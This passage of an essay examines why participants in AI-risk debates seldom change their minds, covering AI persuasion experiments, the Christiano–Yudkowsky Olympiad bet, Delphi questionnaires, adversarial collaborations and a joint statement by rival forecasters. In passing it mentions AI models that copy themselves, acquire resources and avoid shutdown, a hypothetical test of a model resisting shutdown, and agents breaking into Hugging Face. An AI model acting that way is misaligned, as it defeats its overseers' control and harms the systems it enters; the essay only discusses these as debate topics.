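People may also find it less embarrassing to give in to a computer program in an argument than to another person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short online debates about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person was randomly assigned a side to argue and an opponent, either another person or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, then guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

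People who thought they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of coming to agree more with their opponent than people who thought they had faced a human, although the data are compatible with an increase of 3% to 83%. This is only a correlation. People may have found it easier to give way when they thought no person would know they had lost, or well-written arguments may have both persuaded them and made them suspect their opponent was an AI.

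The experiment assigned opponents at random, which gives firmer evidence. GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human unless it also received details such as the participant's age and politics. With those details, the odds that participants would come to agree with it more were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between humans. Participants facing GPT-4 debated a machine either way, so less embarrassment can't explain why the details helped. In every version except the one where GPT-4 had those details, people tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue, as Schwardmann and colleagues' tournament debaters did, even though they were strangers on a website with almost no reputation at stake.

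Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether labelling a chatbot as an AI or as an expert affects how much it changes people's beliefs. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another claim that most experts reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a two-round chat. The experimenters told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert.

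Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims, with no detectable difference between people told they were chatting with an AI and people told it was an expert. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments showing that they thought the expert was human, while 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues found the same result when they left out the people who had guessed correctly that it was an AI. If the main obstacle were admitting an error to another person, confidence should have fallen less in the "expert" group.

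This was still a private chat with a stranger, so the experiment shows little about conceding in front of an audience. But two rounds of chat moved people further than eight weeks of discussion moved the typical participant in the adversarial collaboration. The people in the chats started at about 85% confidence in their conspiracy theories, so a fall of 10 points reduced their odds by a factor of about 1.9. The chatbot could give specific evidence against a particular claim, and much of it was probably new to the person. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already heard the general case for AI risk, and nobody could look up whether it was true.

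### Other reasons to stay put

Ignorance of each other's arguments doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of the other's arguments was mostly accurate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post spotted one important omission. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's first point, that survival would require many things to go right.

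One concerned participant observed that sceptics tend to list the steps that would have to happen for people to go extinct, while the concerned tend to list the steps that would have to happen for people to survive. A sceptic who thinks extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened, would put the risk at about 0.1%. A concerned person who thinks survival requires three steps, each with a 90% chance on the same terms, would put it at about 27%. These figures are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' starting medians, so a gap of that size can arise from different starting assumptions, without arithmetic errors or anyone protecting a reputation.

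The groups also differed in how much they trusted long chains of argument. Sceptics tended to think that theories about complicated events usually fail in practice, and they wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Concerned participants thought that past trends were a poor guide to something so new. As one commenter suggested, this difference may partly follow from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another commenter wondered whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on every subject or only on AI. If only on AI, attachment to the conclusion would be a plausible reason. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying the same difference in other debates.

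The participants also had few chances to prove each other wrong soon. One of the near-term questions likely to shift their views most was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to move. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate accounts for the full 0.1%.

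Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date at which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. One reader found these dates hard to interpret because it wasn't clear whether people who relied on trustworthy AI advisers would count as displaced.

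The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The groups would be unlikely to come this close if their members were giving their camp's answer to every question. But they stayed furthest apart on extinction by 2100, a question on which the sceptics had already gone on record.

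Participants could also agree that an event might happen and draw opposite conclusions from it. They considered what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would become more worried about AI, eight less worried, and four neither. One concerned participant thought such growth would mean AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while another thought it would show that people had learned to control AI.

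Truong, Puranam and Koçak's *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a broader analysis of the premises behind opinions on AI risk. For existential risk, premises about cause and effect made up 29% of all premises but 40% of those at the root of disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of all premises and 26% of those at the root, while value judgments made up 17% of all premises but only 11% of those at the root. The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about how the world works than about values.

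Finding the premises on which people differ doesn't explain why they hold them. Someone could accept a causal claim because it protects a conclusion they have defended for years. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why their two groups reason so differently. They list social incentives among the possible causes, along with professional training, personality and knowledge of AI. A researcher whose colleagues admire long theoretical arguments may have learned to trust such arguments, and would still trust them when filling in an anonymous form.

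## Which formats make it easier to concede, and what do they cost?

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did not change their minds much, even though their names were hidden from the public. In a bet, by contrast, both people state their positions under their own names and agree in advance what would count as losing. The loser then has one small, specific thing to admit, and everyone expects to hear it.

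### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The best-documented example came out of the 2021 MIRI conversations. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

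If an AI won gold, Christiano would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, which means doubling the odds that Yudkowsky's view is the better one. If none did, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, since both men had thought gold was unlikely.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his other views. It might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his credence in a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. A bronze or silver would change nothing. This proved useful in 2024, when, according to the programmer Simon Willison, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver by solving four problems, taking up to three days on some.

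In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. OpenAI's model had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. A gold that year had looked unlikely on prediction markets, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025).

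Before the contest, Christiano had used the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, to post detailed conditions under which he would "concede or claim victory". The conditions covered partial credit, running time and how to tell whether a company had adjusted its system after seeing the problems. The market would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", so it didn't need a statement from Yudkowsky. Both models missed problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his other prediction held up that year.

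Christiano's concession is one of the clearest in the debate, and the bet format made it easy. Everyone could see the result, so he would have gained nothing by denying it. He also lost little by conceding, because he had said from the start that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The main drawback of betting is that it can be hard to find a question that both captures the real dispute and can be settled. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for one closer to their disagreement than the Olympiad bet, but failed. Yudkowsky had named several events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to arrange for Yudkowsky to collect before the end of the world. By the time the Olympiad bet was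 settled, nearly four years after the original conversation, one commenter had lost track of which underlying models had led to the disagreement.

Christiano also reported that stating a number early had affected him. His first reaction, in a chatroom in 2021, was that a gold was well over five years away. He raised his estimate the same week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In 2025 he wrote that "a desire for consistency" had helped keep the final figure low, although he thought unexpectedly fast AI progress mattered more. Few participants in the AI debate have described this effect on a particular estimate.

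A bet can oblige the loser to concede, but not others on the losing side, and the loser may still dispute the terms. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reported in *Open Thread 390* that the man who had bet against him about AI image generators had conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods who was not a party to the bet, said Alexander's victory post attacked a straw man.

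### What the gold medals imply about catastrophe

Yudkowsky gave a gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now think Yudkowsky's twice as likely as Christiano's.

To see how this affects an estimate of AI catastrophe risk, suppose that Yudkowsky's view implies a 90% risk and Christiano's a 20% risk. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

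| Factor in favour of Yudkowsky's view | Weight on his view | Overall estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the result) | 50% | 55% |
| 1.05 | 51% | 56% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested the factor of 1.05, arguing that a doubling was far too strong because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking about mathematics problems, and someone can misjudge those problems but be right about AI in general. A one-point move therefore seems more reasonable than a twelve-point move.

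Christiano's plan for updating gives another estimate of the effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk is 40% if there is a hard takeoff and 15% if there isn't. Raising the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% would then increase the overall risk from 22.5% to 27.5%. His stated figures imply that if no AI had won gold, his credence in a hard takeoff should have fallen only from 30% to about 28%; neither man was ever likely to learn much from the bet.

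Agreement on who had won the bet didn't settle what the medals showed or how much anyone should change their mind about AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* treated the result as a big deal because general-purpose language models had achieved it without tools.

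### Anonymous estimates

The Delphi method was an early attempt to make changing one's mind less embarrassing. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the early 1950s, partly because people are reluctant to abandon opinions they have stated in public. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers then show everyone a summary, usually the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and ask them to answer again. After several rounds, the median becomes the group's answer. Participants can change their answer a lot between rounds without their colleagues knowing who did.

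*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports RAND's experiments on whether this makes groups more accurate. The participants were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and they answered questions whose answers the experimenters could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others after discussion. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on 7. If each method were equally likely to be more accurate on any question, a result at least this favourable to the questionnaires would occur about 13% of the time.

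In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's answers and tried again. The median answer improved on eight questions, got worse on four and stayed the same on the rest. They then talked in small groups, after which the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Dalkey also cites a study of economic forecasts in which Delphi groups were more accurate than groups using their usual methods on 13 indices and less accurate on two. Together, the results favour anonymous feedback over discussion, but not by much.

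These experiments show less about conceding, because the students had no reason to defend a guess about telephones in Africa. They did move towards the median in the second round, but people can do that because they think the others probably know better or because they dislike being the odd one out, even in secret. The experimenters could also check whether the group had moved towards the truth about telephones, whereas nobody could check an estimate of AI catastrophe risk for decades.

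The median would also be a strange summary to show a panel as divided as the one in the 2023 collaboration. If eleven members put the risk near 0.1% and ten near 25%, the organisers would report a group opinion of about 0.1%. Replacing one sceptic with one worried person would change that to about 25%.

In *Delphi Assessment*, a harsh critique published by RAND itself, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged users to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Delphi remained in use, and Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, describes it as best practice for quantifying the results of group judgment. Its popularity shows that organisations find it useful, but not that it helps experts give up mistaken positions.

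MIRI tried another kind of anonymity in "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions", a transcript it released in November 2021. Yudkowsky had talked online that September with an invited group about what anyone could do to reduce the danger from AI. The transcript gives his name and labels everyone else "Anonymous". This let the others ask naive questions or criticise well-known organisations without readers knowing who they were, though presumably the people in the chat could often tell.

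The arrangement protected the questioners but not Yudkowsky, who had the most public position to defend. It also makes the transcript almost useless for studying changes of mind. Because the questioners share one label, a reader can't tell whether a doubtful question near the start and a gloomy remark near the end came from the same person. The separate aliases in the 2023 collaboration avoided this problem.

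### Tests with a promised concession

Some people have proposed going further than a bet. Two prominent opponents, such as Yudkowsky and LeCun, would choose an experiment for which they predict different results, have a mixed team run it, and promise beforehand that the loser will concede in public. The promise should make conceding easier, since the audience has already heard both sides call the test fair, and breaking the promise would look worse than losing.

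The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration for two decades, but he had reasons to doubt that it would get people to concede. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he describes a dispute with his wife, fellow psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible way to fit it to her theory. When she designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer when they need to explain away a result.

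Kahneman thought that people who agreed to a test and then explained away its result were acting in good faith. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory. It takes effort to think of the small adjustment that would let the theory survive a bad result, so they provisionally agree that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backward to the adjustment, which is much easier. They then believe that their only mistake was accepting the test.

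A promise to concede works on people who know they have lost and don't want to say so, but much less well on people who sincerely think the test turned out to be a bad one. This would probably be a serious problem in a dispute about AI. Suppose LeCun and Yudkowsky agreed to test whether a model would resist being shut down. Whoever lost could object to the test, and might be right. If the model resisted, LeCun could blame its design, as he did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If it didn't, Yudkowsky could reply that it was too weak for the result to show anything about superintelligence.

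Kahneman's rules for adversarial collaborations required both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and allowed each to propose another afterward. This is more realistic than having them promise to concede, but it gives the audience no clear moment when one side has lost.

Even a public retraction may not change the main belief. Kahneman devoted an important chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to experiments on priming, including one in which thinking about old age made people walk more slowly. When other researchers largely discredited this work, he publicly retracted the chapter. He later said he couldn't think of a single important opinion he had changed as a result.

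Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side "openly admitted thorough defeat". They suggest writing down beliefs, methods and the meaning of each possible result before a study begins, which would make it harder to reinterpret the outcome. They also suspect that scholars who fear their theories are weak avoid these projects, so they propose recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters, who have less to lose. For AI risk, that would mean leaving out the famous people whose concessions the public would notice.

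Conceding is harder still in disputes without a decisive experiment, which include much of the argument about AI catastrophe. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports an adversarial collaboration on a philosophical question and warns that without the standard of a concrete experiment "it can be much harder to pry a theorist from their theory".

AI may reduce the work of preparation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the two camps' claims, helped to identify the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two studies. When the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged, so named scientists moved closer on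 a question they had argued about in print. But the project wasn't compared with one that had no AI assistance, and the convergence may have come from the experiments rather than the AI. The disputed question was also narrow enough for two studies to address.

*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system that replaces human advocates with AI agents, each representing a rival theory of how people learn categories. The agents propose experiments, and the system chooses the one it expects to be most informative. The researchers tested whether the system could identify which theory had generated simulated data. This format prevents advocates' concern for their reputations from distorting the choice of experiment, but it doesn't require anyone to concede. A theory's human supporters could still find clever ways to explain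 away the results.

### The common-ground statement

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by writers from two opposing camps. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until they felt it represented their views.

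A joint text makes agreement easy because everybody signs the same sentence at the same time, so nobody appears to have given in. The five authors and Carlini agreed on eleven points, including that researchers have not solved alignment, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, that developers should be open about their safety measures, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

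Almost all of this agreement seems to predate the project, which began at a two-day workshop in July 2025. Several of its authors tried there to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to fail. They don't describe anyone persuading anyone else. The one change of view they record is that the three *AI 2027* authors had come to expect strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, somewhat later than they had in April. They attribute this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

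Some of the agreement is conditional. Both sides accept that strong AGI, if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. *AI 2027* predicted that this would probably happen and Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed, so both sides could accept the statement without changing their minds. But Kapoor and Narayanan add that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Readers can hold them to that, which makes it more valuable than several of the points on which everyone agreed.

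All the authors also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". A year later, Lifland and his colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, so they probably no longer hold that view.

A joint statement can make a dispute look smaller than it is. This one gives no probability of catastrophe, although its authors describe their disagreement about the long-term future as wild. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. One reader of the joint statement asked its authors what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and they replied that they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures.

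Kahneman had a similar experience with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They spent six or seven years on a joint paper, despite objections from their own camps, and agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. They became close friends but, by Kahneman's account, still "did not really agree".

### Why keep the record open?

All of these formats work better when readers can check what people originally said. In 2025, traders in the Olympiad market argued over whether solving the 2024 problems would count. They quoted Christiano's words from 2022, and he settled it by pointing to his condition that the AI must exist before the contest. One trader on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had feared that somebody would admit to being wrong by the letter but claim to be right in spirit. Public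 terms would have made that claim hard to defend.

Open records also put pressure on experts to prepare, as seems to have happened at the Federal Reserve. Anonymity removes some of that pressure. Dalkey thought it an advantage that Delphi allows "a sharing of responsibility that is refreshing" and frees people from their inhibitions. But a government relying on the result might prefer a particular person to be responsible for it.

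Secrecy can hide bargaining too. When authors revise a joint statement in private, readers can't tell whether a sentence records a shared belief or a trade of concessions. Anonymity also makes errors harder to correct. Yudkowsky could correct Shah's draft summary because it named him, but a participant known only as "Anonymous" would have to choose between correcting a misreading and staying anonymous.

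When participants each use an alias and record forecasts before and after a discussion, readers keep part of what an open record offers. They can see which aliases changed their forecasts, by how much and for what stated reason, and can learn from the arguments. But they can't compare an estimate given under an alias with what the same person says on stage. Researchers could make that comparison if participants let them confidentially link the alias to the person and publish only the totals.
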